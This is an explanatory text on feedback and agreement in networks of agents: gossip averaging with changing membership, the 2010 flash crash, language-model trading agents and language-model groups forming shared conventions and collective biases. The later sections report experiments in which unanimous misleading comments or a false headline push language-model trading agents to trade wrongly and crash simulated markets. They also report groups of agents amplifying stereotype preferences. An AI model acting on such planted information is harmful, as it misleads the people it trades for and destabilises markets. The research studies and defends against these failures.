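Normally, the only way to find out what a set of local rules will produce is to run or simulate the system, as Casadei, Damiani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software Engineering for Collective Cyber-Physical Ecosystems*. Aggregate computing makes prediction easier by limiting what programmers write. If they use only self-stabilising blocks, they can derive the final outcome from the program itself.

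According to *Flexible Distributed Particle Filtering for the Internet of Things via Aggregate Computing* (2026), the languages for programming such networks need only three basic constructs: reading neighbours' values, updating a stored value from round to round, and splitting the devices into groups that run different branches of the program. The paper uses one such language, Collektive, for particle filtering, a method that estimates something uncertain, such as the position of a moving object, from many weighted guesses.

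Aggregate computing is designed for collectives, such as a swarm of similar robots. Casadei and colleagues distinguish these from composites, whose parts have different functions, such as the software modules that run a factory machine. Aggregate computing fits a network of near-identical sensors from one manufacturer well, but it fits a city's mixture of cars, phones and traffic lights only where those devices share a task and can run the same program.

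### Averaging by gossip

The averaging program built from G and C needs a source device, and its answer becomes less accurate whenever the paths to that device change. Gossip averaging needs neither a source nor paths. Two devices meet at random, and both replace their values with the mean of the two. Each exchange leaves the total unchanged, so the average stays the same while the values move closer together.

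Let V be the disagreement, the mean squared distance of the n values from their average. If two devices hold x and y, the sum of the squares of all the values falls by

x² + y² − 2 × ((x + y)/2)² = (x − y)²/2

so V falls by (x − y)²/(2n). For a random pair of different devices, the expected value of (x − y)² is 2nV/(n − 1). The expected fall in V is therefore V/(n − 1), and each exchange multiplies the expected disagreement by

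1 − 1/(n − 1)

For example, four devices with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 have an average of 25 and a disagreement V of 125. If the devices holding 10 and 40 meet and average their values, V drops to 12.5. If those holding 10 and 20 meet instead, it drops only to 112.5. The mean of V after one meeting, taken over all six possible pairs, is 83.3. This is two thirds of 125, which matches the formula.

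In a network of 100 devices, about 456 exchanges cut the expected disagreement to 1% of its initial value. That is about nine per device, since each exchange involves two devices, and the number per device hardly changes in larger networks. But the calculation assumes that any two devices can meet and that no device joins or leaves.

### When members keep changing

Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed what happens to gossip when they drop the assumption of fixed membership. In their model, each event is either an exchange or, with probability p, a replacement, in which a random device leaves and a new one takes its place. The newcomer's value comes from a fixed distribution with variance σ². (Their exchanges reduce disagreement by the factor 1 − 1/n, because they allow a device to be paired with itself, in which case nothing happens.)

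Exchanges reduce the disagreement, and newcomers bring it back. In a large network, an exchange removes about V/n on average. A replacement takes away a typical member's contribution, V/n, and adds a newcomer's, σ²/n. The two effects balance when

(1 − p) × V/n = p × (σ² − V)/n

which gives V = pσ². If there are K exchanges for every replacement, p is 1/(K + 1), so disagreement settles at σ²/(K + 1) instead of zero. The next table compares this with a network in which all the devices are present from the start and then carry out the same number of exchanges per device.

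| Exchanges per replacement (K) | Members keep changing: disagreement as a share of σ² | Fixed membership: disagreement as a share of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.005% |

With fixed membership, each additional exchange per device removes a constant proportion of the remaining disagreement. With turnover, the network has to communicate about twice as much to halve the disagreement. Even slow turnover therefore makes a large difference.

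In *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond*, Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to networks whose size varies. If devices arrive at a constant rate and each one leaves at random, the disagreement settles at no more than about σ² divided by the ratio of exchanges to departures. If devices arrive but never leave, the disagreement tends to zero, because each newcomer makes up a smaller share of the growing network. The researchers also simulated the fixed-size model 10,000 times with 50 devices and 19 exchanges per replacement, and the average disagreement matched the predicted 5% of σ². These results are averages over many runs, and the theory doesn't yet describe how far a single network can differ from them.

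Devices can also agree on an inaccurate value. Suppose the four devices above have agreed on 25, and the one that measured 40 leaves. The other three still hold 25, although their own readings average 20. Further gossip can't correct this, because the devices no longer use their original readings.

### The smallest possible error

A more sophisticated algorithm could keep and exchange the original readings. In *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx (2020) calculated how well this could work by imagining devices that have unlimited memory, pass on everything they have received, and have the correct figures for the network's size, replacement rate and distribution of readings. No real algorithm using the same exchanges can do better.

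Even the best possible estimates contain errors, because information gets old. Suppose a device holds an old reading from another device, which has an 80% chance of still being in the network. If readings have mean zero and variance σ², the best estimate is 0.8 times the old reading, and the expected squared error is (1 − 0.8²)σ², or 36% of σ². Averaging such errors over all devices gives a lower bound on the error for the whole network.

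In the most favourable case, a device receives all the current readings at once whenever it updates. Even then, with ten devices that each update 20 times on average before they leave, the mean squared error can't fall below about 0.8% of σ². The bound is higher if information has to spread through exchanges between pairs of devices. The information then spreads like an infection, where each exchange passes it on and each replacement erases it from one device.

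Simulated gossip among 5, 10 and 20 devices had errors well above these bounds. The bounds also fall as the network grows, while gossip's error hardly changes. Gossip stores only one number per device and doesn't use the size of the network, so better algorithms may be possible. But the bounds assume ideal devices with so much information that the gap probably overstates what a practical algorithm could gain.

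### What stability means when the membership changes

A system with constant turnover never comes to rest, so the usual definition of stability doesn't fit it. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between a state with 200 members and one with 201. *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus* (Franceschelli and Frasca, 2019) solves both problems. It measures how far the system is, at each moment, from the point where it would settle if its members, links and inputs stopped changing. This distance is a root mean square over the current members, so networks of different sizes can be compared.

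The system is open stable with radius R if, for any distance larger than R, starting it close enough to the target keeps it within that distance of the target for all time. Movement inside the radius doesn't count as instability.

Their sufficient conditions come in two parts. Between arrivals and departures the system must be contractive, meaning that each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most γ, a number below 1. And the effect of arrivals and departures must be bounded, which the theorem spells out as three requirements:

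- The target moves by at most B per step.
- Newcomers start close to the target, so that together they add at most H to the distance.
- The membership doesn't shrink too fast. If a share β² of the members is the least that can remain after one step, β must be larger than γ.

The distance after each step is then at most γ/β times the previous distance, plus B + H. Repeating this gives the radius:

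R = (B + H) / (1 − γ/β)

Suppose γ is 0.9, B is 0.1 degrees and H is 0.4 degrees. R is then 5 degrees if the network never shrinks and 9.7 degrees if up to 10% of the devices can leave in one step. If 19% can leave in one step, β equals γ and the theorem gives no guarantee. This is one reason many devices leaving at once, as with the solar inverters, is a different problem from ordinary turnover.

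Franceschelli and Frasca applied the theorem to an algorithm in which each device moves towards its neighbours' values and also, by a fraction α, towards its own reading. Each device's pull towards its own reading makes the system contractive, with γ = 1 − α, and gradually removes the influence of members that have left. But it also keeps the devices from agreeing completely. A larger α removes departed members' influence faster but leaves the devices further from the true average.

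In a simulated network of 200 devices with α = 0.1, each step had a 10% chance of a device joining and a 6% chance of another leaving. The readings were between 0 and 1. The radius from the theorem was 17.4, but the network stayed much closer to its target than that. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the error won't grow without limit, but it is of little use for predicting how accurate the network will be.

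Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Distributed Quantized Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems with Dynamic Communication Links* (2025) describes an algorithm that lets devices with little bandwidth and changing links agree on a rounded average in finite time. Given the lower bounds above, such agreement can only last until the next replacement. *Multi-cluster distributed optimization in open multi-agent systems over directed graphs* (2025) covers devices that jointly look for the best solution to a problem. In its simulation of up to seven devices, the best solution itself moved when one device left and another returned, and the devices' estimates could briefly spike. The spikes could be particularly large if the device that joined or left had many links or a strong influence on the objective being optimised.

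### Dishonest members

The proofs for both tasks assume that devices follow the rule and report their values truthfully. In the line of five devices, suppose A is an exit and E falsely reports 0. D then takes 10 and C still takes 20, but C's shortest route could now lead to either A or E. Anyone at D who follows the values walks to E, where there is no exit. Self-stabilisation doesn't help, because the neighbours can't tell the false report from a real source, so the network reliably settles on the wrong answer.

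Gossip is even easier to manipulate. If one device always reports 100 and ignores the averages, a network with fixed membership ends up at 100, however many honest devices it has. A false value has less influence in the algorithm that pulls each device's estimate towards its own reading, but a large enough one can still move the result by any amount.

Recent theory allows for hostile members if their hostility follows a known rule. Xue, Xiong and Song (2025), in *Consensus Tracking of Perturbed Open Multi-Agent Systems with Repelling Antagonistic Interactions*, consider agents that push each other's values apart, in networks with lasting disturbances and occasional breaks in communication. *Stability of Open Multi-agent Systems over Dynamic Signed Digraphs* (2026) lets links switch between cooperative and antagonistic while members join and leave, building on a framework that requires changes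 to be far enough apart on average. These models represent hostility as a link with a negative sign, so they do not cover a member that reports whatever suits it.

Byzantine consensus methods can handle members that behave arbitrarily, but they generally need more than two thirds of the members to work correctly. This condition is hard to check in an open network, where one owner could add hundreds of devices under different names.

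### Members that run different programs, or AI models

Self-stabilisation also depends on all devices running the same program. The proof that two versions of a block give the same final result applies only if the whole network uses the same version, so it doesn't cover a network in which only half of the phones have installed an update.

Some collectives share a learned program instead of a handwritten one. Casadei and colleagues describe methods in which a learning algorithm uses data from the whole simulated system to train a controller, which every robot then runs using only its own observations. The evidence that these controllers work comes from simulations, so a swarm can behave well in every simulated case and still fail to recover when several robots leave in a way that the training didn't include.

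Groups of language-model agents can also fail to settle. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) studies fixed groups of such agents that try to agree on an answer. A common test counts a group as agreed once more than two thirds of its agents give the same answer, but this ignores the beliefs behind the answers. In the paper's analysis, agents with supportive partners tend to settle, while those with conflicting partners can drift apart or oscillate, and oscillation is one of the failures that the self-stabilising blocks exclude.

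A language model may also respond differently to nearly identical situations, as the simulated drivers did on the ring road. An agent that does this can keep changing its value even if nothing around it changes, so the network has no final state. One plausible design treats the model's output as an input, like a temperature reading, and leaves the coordination to proven blocks. The network would then settle whenever the outputs stayed the same for long enough. But all the agents' owners would have to install the same coordination program, which is unlikely on an open platform such as Moltbook, a social network whose AI agents belong to many people.

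## Trading programs and the 2010 flash crash

Traders in a financial market respond mostly to the price and to how much others are trading, and their own orders change both. On 6 May 2010 this feedback helped to drive US share prices sharply down and back up in little more than half an hour. The official account of this "flash crash" is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the regulators' audit trail, which records every trade and the accounts on both sides, to compare how different kinds of trader behaved that day and on the three days before.

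### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth roughly $50,000. Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day, and a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts to protect the value of shares it owned. The program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

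| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 of them while the price falls |
| Shortly before 2:45:28 | In 14 seconds, fast trading firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day; the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
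| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the fall |

The price moved most sharply in the last moments before the pause. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second. Its range during that hour was 87.75 points.

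### How selling led to more selling

A person selling a large holding would normally slow down when the price started to fall. The program's rule depended only on volume, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that it placed more sell orders as volume rose. Other traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them. Each resale counted as volume, so the program sold more in the next minute. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post, calls this positive feedback, another name for amplifying feedback.

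A simplified calculation shows how the loop's strength depends on the reselling. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and each contract the program sells changes hands g times within the minute. Then

next minute's volume = 20,000 + g × 9% × this minute's volume

| Times each contract changes hands (g) | Volume per minute settles at | Program sells per minute |
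|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 36,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 18,000 |
| 12 | never settles | keeps rising |

The loop runs away once g exceeds about 11, which is 1 divided by 9%.

On 6 May the program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute on average while the price was falling, so the loop probably sped up the selling without accelerating out of control. The program then sold the other 40,000 contracts in six or seven minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. The speed of selling therefore can't explain the crash by itself, and it also mattered whether anyone was willing to buy and hold the contracts.

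### Why the fast traders passed the contracts on

Many trades in the E-mini have an intermediary on one side, a trader who buys from people who want to sell now and sells to people who want to buy a little later. Kirilenko and colleagues identified these accounts by looking for ones that traded all day while holding very little. They called the 16 most active accounts High Frequency Traders and the others, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. High Frequency Traders accounted for about a third of all volume, and Market Makers for a tenth.

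Neither fast traders nor market makers could absorb a sale of this size. Fast traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never more than 1,500. During the fall, sellers who meant to stay out of the market sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Once the fast traders had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they sold, often to other fast traders. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, called this "hot potato volume" and said that high volume was not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much.

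The fast traders behaved much as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with the price, and found almost the same relationship during the fall as on the three previous days. For the market makers, this relationship changed. Some of them didn't trade at all on 6 May, and their share of volume dropped from 10.5% to 9%.

But a trading rule that does little harm on an ordinary day can make a crash worse. On all four days, the fast traders tended to take the last orders at a price just before it moved. On the three earlier days, they made 55% of the sales that used up waiting buy orders immediately before a price fall, compared with 34% of all sales to waiting buy orders. This costs other traders a fraction of a cent per dollar when buyers are plentiful, but when buyers are scarce it helps use up the few buy orders left. Shortly before the pause,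 the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

The audit trail contains only completed trades, so it can't show who cancelled buy orders as the price fell. The fast traders may have cancelled theirs even though their trades followed the usual pattern.

### Was it the large seller or the fast traders?

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, rejected the idea that the large seller caused the crash. It pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the seller made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall (CME Group, 2010). CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but these figures don't conflict with the official account. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell less than 9% of the current minute's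 volume when volume is growing quickly.

The program's share of volume is also misleading, because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands. During the fall, the program sold 35,000 contracts, and long-term sellers sold 34,000 more than long-term buyers bought. Without the program, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same.

Eric Hunsader, head of the data company Nanex, blamed a different trader. He told Euromoney that someone bought 3,000 contracts from the large seller and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up ten levels of buy orders and setting off so much repricing elsewhere that data systems couldn't keep up. A sale like that could explain a sudden drop, but only because so few buyers were left.

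In a 2015 case, the US government alleged that the trader Navinder Sarao had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others while intending to cancel them. CME Group (2015) responded that, according to its own analysis, the futures market did not cause the crash. According to *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied detailed market data and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. They blamed market conditions combined with a large sell order executed in a particularly disruptive way, which supports the regulators' account.

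Another explanation is that a link between markets failed. Normally, when E-minis become cheap relative to the corresponding shares, some traders buy the E-minis and sell the shares, which brings in buying power from the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, find suggestive evidence that this trade broke down, which would have left the large seller with only the buyers in the E-mini market. According to the INSEAD business school's account of the study in INSEAD Knowledge, prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash.

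These accounts are mostly compatible. There is good evidence that the large sale created the imbalance, and that the intermediaries' small holdings made them unable to absorb it. It is harder to say how much the fast traders added. In an earlier version of the audit-trail study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) wrote that the fast traders' selling appeared to have made the fall worse, while in the final version, published in 2017, they emphasised that the fast traders' pattern of trading didn't change. Both claims can be true, and since the crash happened only once, nobody can observe how the same sale would have gone without the fast traders.

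### How correcting a price can make it worse

The program sold 75,000 contracts regardless of price. Many traders buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high. This is damping feedback, but more of it does not always make prices more accurate. If many traders correct the same error at once, they can push the price past the right value and leave it further away than before.

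Suppose N traders all know what an asset is worth. Each one orders λ contracts for every dollar of mispricing, and each contract ordered moves the price by m dollars. If they all act on the same price, then

new error = old error × (1 − N × λ × m)

If the product N × λ × m is below 1, the price moves steadily towards the right value. Between 1 and 2, the price overshoots but the error still shrinks. Above 2, the error grows at every step. Similarly, evenly spaced traffic breaks down if drivers respond too strongly to a gap.

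For example, suppose the asset is worth $100 and its price starts at $110. Each trader orders one contract per dollar of mispricing, and each contract moves the price by half a cent.

| Step | 100 traders (product 0.5) | 300 traders (product 1.5) | 500 traders (product 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110.00 | $110.00 | $110.00 |
| 1 | $105.00 | $95.00 | $85.00 |
| 2 | $102.50 | $102.50 | $122.50 |
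| 3 | $101.25 | $98.75 | $66.25 |
| 4 | $100.63 | $100.63 | $150.63 |

The traders in the last column follow the same rule as those in the first, and they always trade in the right direction. They go wrong only because they act simultaneously. If the same 500 traders placed their orders one after another, each responding to the price the last one left, every order would remove 0.5% of the remaining error, and the price would end at about $100.82.

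A market can also become unstable without gaining any traders, because m depends on how many orders are waiting. If the price moves twice as far per contract when half the waiting orders disappear, losing 99% of them makes m a hundred times larger and raises the product from a very stable 0.05 to 5. About that share of the buy orders disappeared on 6 May. This shows why traders who normally steady a market may not do so when few orders are waiting, but it doesn't explain the flash crash, which began with a seller who wasn't correcting anything.

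### Traders run by language models

Language models now trade too. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) counts 80 studies that tested language-model trading systems in backtests, simulations or live trading. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some models place orders with real money. The broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026.

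Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what happens to a market when language models replace other traders. They simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The other traders, called noise traders, bought and sold at random. The language models received the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

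The average gap between price and value fell steadily as the share of traders that were language models rose. When all the traders were language models, those that traded most strongly on a mispricing did best.

| Model | Order size per dollar of mispricing (λ) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

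Stronger correction therefore made prices more accurate, as the small model predicts when the product stays below 1. But adding traders couldn't make Ross and colleagues' market unstable. In their model, the price moves by δ times the average order, where δ measures how thin the market is. Doubling the number of traders halves the effect of each order, so the error is multiplied by 1 − δλ, which doesn't depend on N. Averaging the orders is reasonable if new traders bring more waiting orders. On 6 May, however, volume was more than double that of the previous days while the waiting buy orders almost vanished.

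Prices can still overshoot in their model if δ is large enough. At the correction strengths in the table, and ignoring limits on the traders' cash and holdings, the error would start to grow at a δ of about 1.3 for Gemini and 1.7 for Sonnet. The language model that corrects most strongly would therefore be the first to become unstable as the market thinned. The simulations did not show this, so for now it is a prediction from the algebra.

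False information shared by all the agents did make the market riskier. In a further experiment, every agent received eight comments per round, all saying that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. With only language models in the market, the average error rose to between five and seven times that of the noise traders alone. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, Haiku 54% and Gemini 68%, whereas all three always traded in the right direction when the comments were mixed and neutral.

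The small model helps explain this. If the true value is 120 and all the traders believe it is 90, they drive the price to 90, and stronger correction gets it there sooner. If half of them believed it was 120, the price would settle at 105. The experiment is an extreme case, because the comments were unanimous, never stopped and told the agents what to do. Real news is usually more mixed, though a convincing hoax could come close to these conditions for a few minutes.

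Volatility also rose with the share of language models, even when the comments were neutral. This is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because a price that follows jumps of 20 and 30 points necessarily moves more than one that doesn't.

#### Errors that don't cancel out

Ross and colleagues also looked for errors that the models share without any misleading comments. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that responded to the mispricing. What remained was similar across models. If σ² is the variance of this remainder for one model and ρ the average correlation between models, the variance of the average of N models is

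(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. Averaging ten models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for ten independent models, and adding thousands more would hardly reduce it further.

More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. Buying models from several suppliers may therefore do little to diversify a market. But there were only seven models, and each appears in several of the 21 pairs, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The market simulations used three models, all well behind the strongest of late 2026, and can't establish that better models make markets riskier.

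The formula also shows why random differences between agents matter less in a market than on a road. Ren and colleagues note that language models don't always make the same decision when given identical inputs. In the simulated traffic, such differences started jams because each car's speed affected the car behind it. In a market, all orders feed into one price, so independent differences largely cancel and the main risk comes from shared ones.

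Ross and colleagues compared the language models with traders who order at random, so their results don't show whether the models herd more or less than people do. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite work showing that language-model agents inherit herding and amplify it. They also fed the decisions of three newer models into a simulated market. Adding 400 agents that sold when the price fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

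### What a pause can do

An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic caused the five-second pause on 6 May. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. Each sale can lower the price to the level of the next order, just as each new rioter in Granovetter's crowd can bring the next person to their threshold. Stop Logic halts trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction that sets one price for all the collected orders.

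A pause interrupts both feedback loops described above. Without trades, there is no new volume for a program to respond to and no falling price to set off further sales. The pause also gives buyers time to arrive. CME Group credits the pause, its own safeguard, with the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing is convincing. The price was collapsing until trading stopped, and it stabilised as soon as trading resumed, even though the large seller was still selling.

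Pausing trading in the E-mini was not enough to steady related markets. While the E-mini was recovering, many individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because of stop-loss orders from private investors. Some trades took place at a penny because trading firms had left token offers to buy that they never expected anyone to accept. CME Group asked regulators to ban these offers and to require similar pauses and price limits in all related markets.

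A trading pause may also fail to start. US exchanges now pause trading in individual shares under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, a false headline made the language-model agents sell their entire holdings. With 400 agents, the price crashed in every run because their orders all arrived within one decision cycle. Yet the pause for large shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline.

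A pause also cannot correct a belief, so if the agents still trust the same false report when the auction opens, they will agree on the wrong price again. People might use the time to check the report, but five seconds is too short for that, and a longer pause would do little for an agent that only rereads the same news feed.

Limits on each agent can act earlier. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, combining an automatic halt that doesn't wait for the language model with hard loss limits outside the model prevented the headline crash and kept the 2010-sized crash from deepening. None of the 15 published designs they reviewed describes such a halt, and none of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. According to Ren and colleagues, the model risk guidance that US banking regulators revised in April 2026 doesn't cover AI agents.

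A cap on how much an agent can hold, or can sell per minute, reduces the orders that reach the market together. A loss limit that makes the agent sell can have the opposite effect, because it is a stop-loss order. If thousands of agents had the same one, they would all sell at the same price, much as the German solar inverters would have disconnected at the same frequency.

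## Language-model agents that settle on a shared convention

A group of agents that only meet in pairs can end up using the same word, even without a common signal like the price that all trading programs in a market respond to. Such an agreement is a convention, a pattern of behaviour that a group shares although another would have worked equally well, such as greeting people with a handshake instead of a bow. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that language-model agents form conventions without anyone coordinating them.

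### The naming game

The experiment used the naming game, which researchers had already studied in theory and with human players. In each interaction, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers both letters and the points from its last five interactions. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own score against "Player 2". The prompt doesn't mention a group, and the agent has no information that its partner keeps changing.

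Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 agents on four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. With all four models, the groups settled on one letter. Except with Llama 2, the oldest model, this took no more than 15 rounds, or about 30 games per agent. A round has as many games as there are agents. Groups of 200 needed a similar number of rounds, and groups that could choose from the whole alphabet also agreed.

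Amplifying feedback leads the agents to agree on a letter. After a match in its first game, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time. A letter that is slightly more common produces more matches, so more agents keep it and more of the others switch to it.

### A preference that no single agent has

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all ten are equally useful and should win about equally often. Sometimes this happens because agents favour one letter from the start. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked "A" on their first move, and the groups always settled on "A".

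But groups also favoured one letter when their members had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, agents with empty memories picked each about half the time. M then won all 40 runs with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude. The Claude result is weak evidence, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, but the other three are far too uneven to be chance.

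This collective bias comes from how the models respond to their memories. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played Q and then M, and its partner had chosen the other letter both times, it chose Q next 45% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose M 85% of the time. These figures would be the same if the model treated the letters alike. Testing an agent with an empty memory can't reveal this difference.

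Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using eleven pairs of words from a benchmark for social stereotypes. They found that interaction can change an individual leaning in three ways:

- **Amplify it.** Agents that already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual leaning would suggest.
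- **Create it.** Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- **Reverse it.** Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

The convention a group settles on depends on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, but groups running QwQ-32B or Phi-4 settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

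### Why larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues also varied group size. In one test, where GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the groups grew. Above a threshold size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

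A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they average out across many pairs, and even a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories has time to take effect. Random errors made Granovetter's larger crowds more predictable for a similar reason.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above the threshold the agents' shared choice isn't a norm, because repeated runs no longer produce different outcomes, and calls it "social scaffolding" instead. If chance determines the word, running the group again may produce a different one, but if the model's responses determine it, every large group running that model will choose the same word.

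### From one agent's probabilities to the whole group

Running a language model for each of 10,000 agents would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues measured the model once and simulated the rest:

1. They listed every memory an agent could have. With two words and up to five remembered games, there are 1,365.
2. For each memory, they gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off the probability it assigned to each word.
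3. They simulated groups whose agents look up these probabilities instead of running the model.
4. They replaced individual agents with the share of the group that has each memory, which gives a mean-field equation.

A check with Phi-4 compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 actual answers for each of 64 memories. The two differed significantly for four memories, and about three such differences would be expected by chance.

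Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that had memory k and have now played again. The double sum counts agents that arrive at memory k. One unit of time is one game per agent. The group can settle where the right-hand side is zero for every memory, though not every such point is stable.

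#### An example with a one-game memory

Suppose agents choose between the words A and B and remember only their last game. After a match, they repeat their word. After a mismatch, an agent that said A switches to B with probability 0.8, and an agent that said B switches to A with probability 0.9, so switching slightly favours A.

Let p be the share of words that are A. In its last game, an agent said and heard A with probability p². It said A and heard B with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. The probability that its next word is A is therefore

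p² + 0.2p(1 − p) + 0.9p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p)

so the mean-field equation reduces to

dp/dt = 0.1p(1 − p)

Nothing changes if everyone says A or everyone says B. But if a few agents in a group that says B start to say A, their share grows by about 10% per game, so agreement on B is unstable. In a group that says A, a small share saying B shrinks at the same rate, so agreement on A is stable.

The table shows the share of A for three groups whose agents differ only in their first choice.

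| Games per agent | 40% choose A first | 50% choose A first | 60% choose A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 64% | 73% | 80% |
| 20 | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| 40 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

The same small asymmetry reverses the leaning in the left column, creates one in the middle and amplifies one on the right.

The equation describes a very large group, but for two agents with no initial preference, one can calculate the outcome exactly. They match on A in their first game with probability 25%, and on B with probability 25%. After a mismatch, they match on A with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% and on B with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, and otherwise they mismatch again. So 18/26, or 69%, of the pairs that start with a mismatch end on A. A pair therefore ends on A with a probability of about 60% (25% + 50% × 69%), whereas a very large group always ends on A.

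Predicting which convention real language models will settle on requires accounting for more than their last game. In Ashery and colleagues' data, a Llama 3.1 agent that said Q and heard M said Q again with probability 0.049, and one that said M and heard Q switched to Q with probability 0.995. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so a one-game memory predicts that Q wins. When the agents remembered five games, M won every run.

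#### What the full equation shows

Flint and colleagues calculate that groups of GPT-4o or Phi-4 agents have two stable states for each of the eleven word pairs, one for agreement on each word. A large group that starts with empty memories always settles on the favoured word, but a group that already agreed on the other word would keep it. For Llama 3.1, agreement on the less favoured word is usually unstable. Large Llama groups never agreed on either word for the pairs "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", and the calculation also predicts a lasting mixture for these pairs.

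### How many committed agents it takes to change a convention

Once a group has a convention, a committed minority may be able to overturn it. These are agents that always use a different word, whatever they hear. In the one-game example, let a share c of the group always say B. The other agents hear A less often, and the equation for the share of A among them becomes

dp/dt = p[0.9(1 − c) − 0.8 − 0.1(1 − c)p]

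If 5% of the group is committed to B, A drops from 100% to 58% of the other agents' words and stays there. If 10% is committed, A drops to 11%. If more than 1/9 of the group (about 11%) is committed, A disappears. A single agent committed to A can be enough to move the group from B to A, because agreement on B was already unstable.
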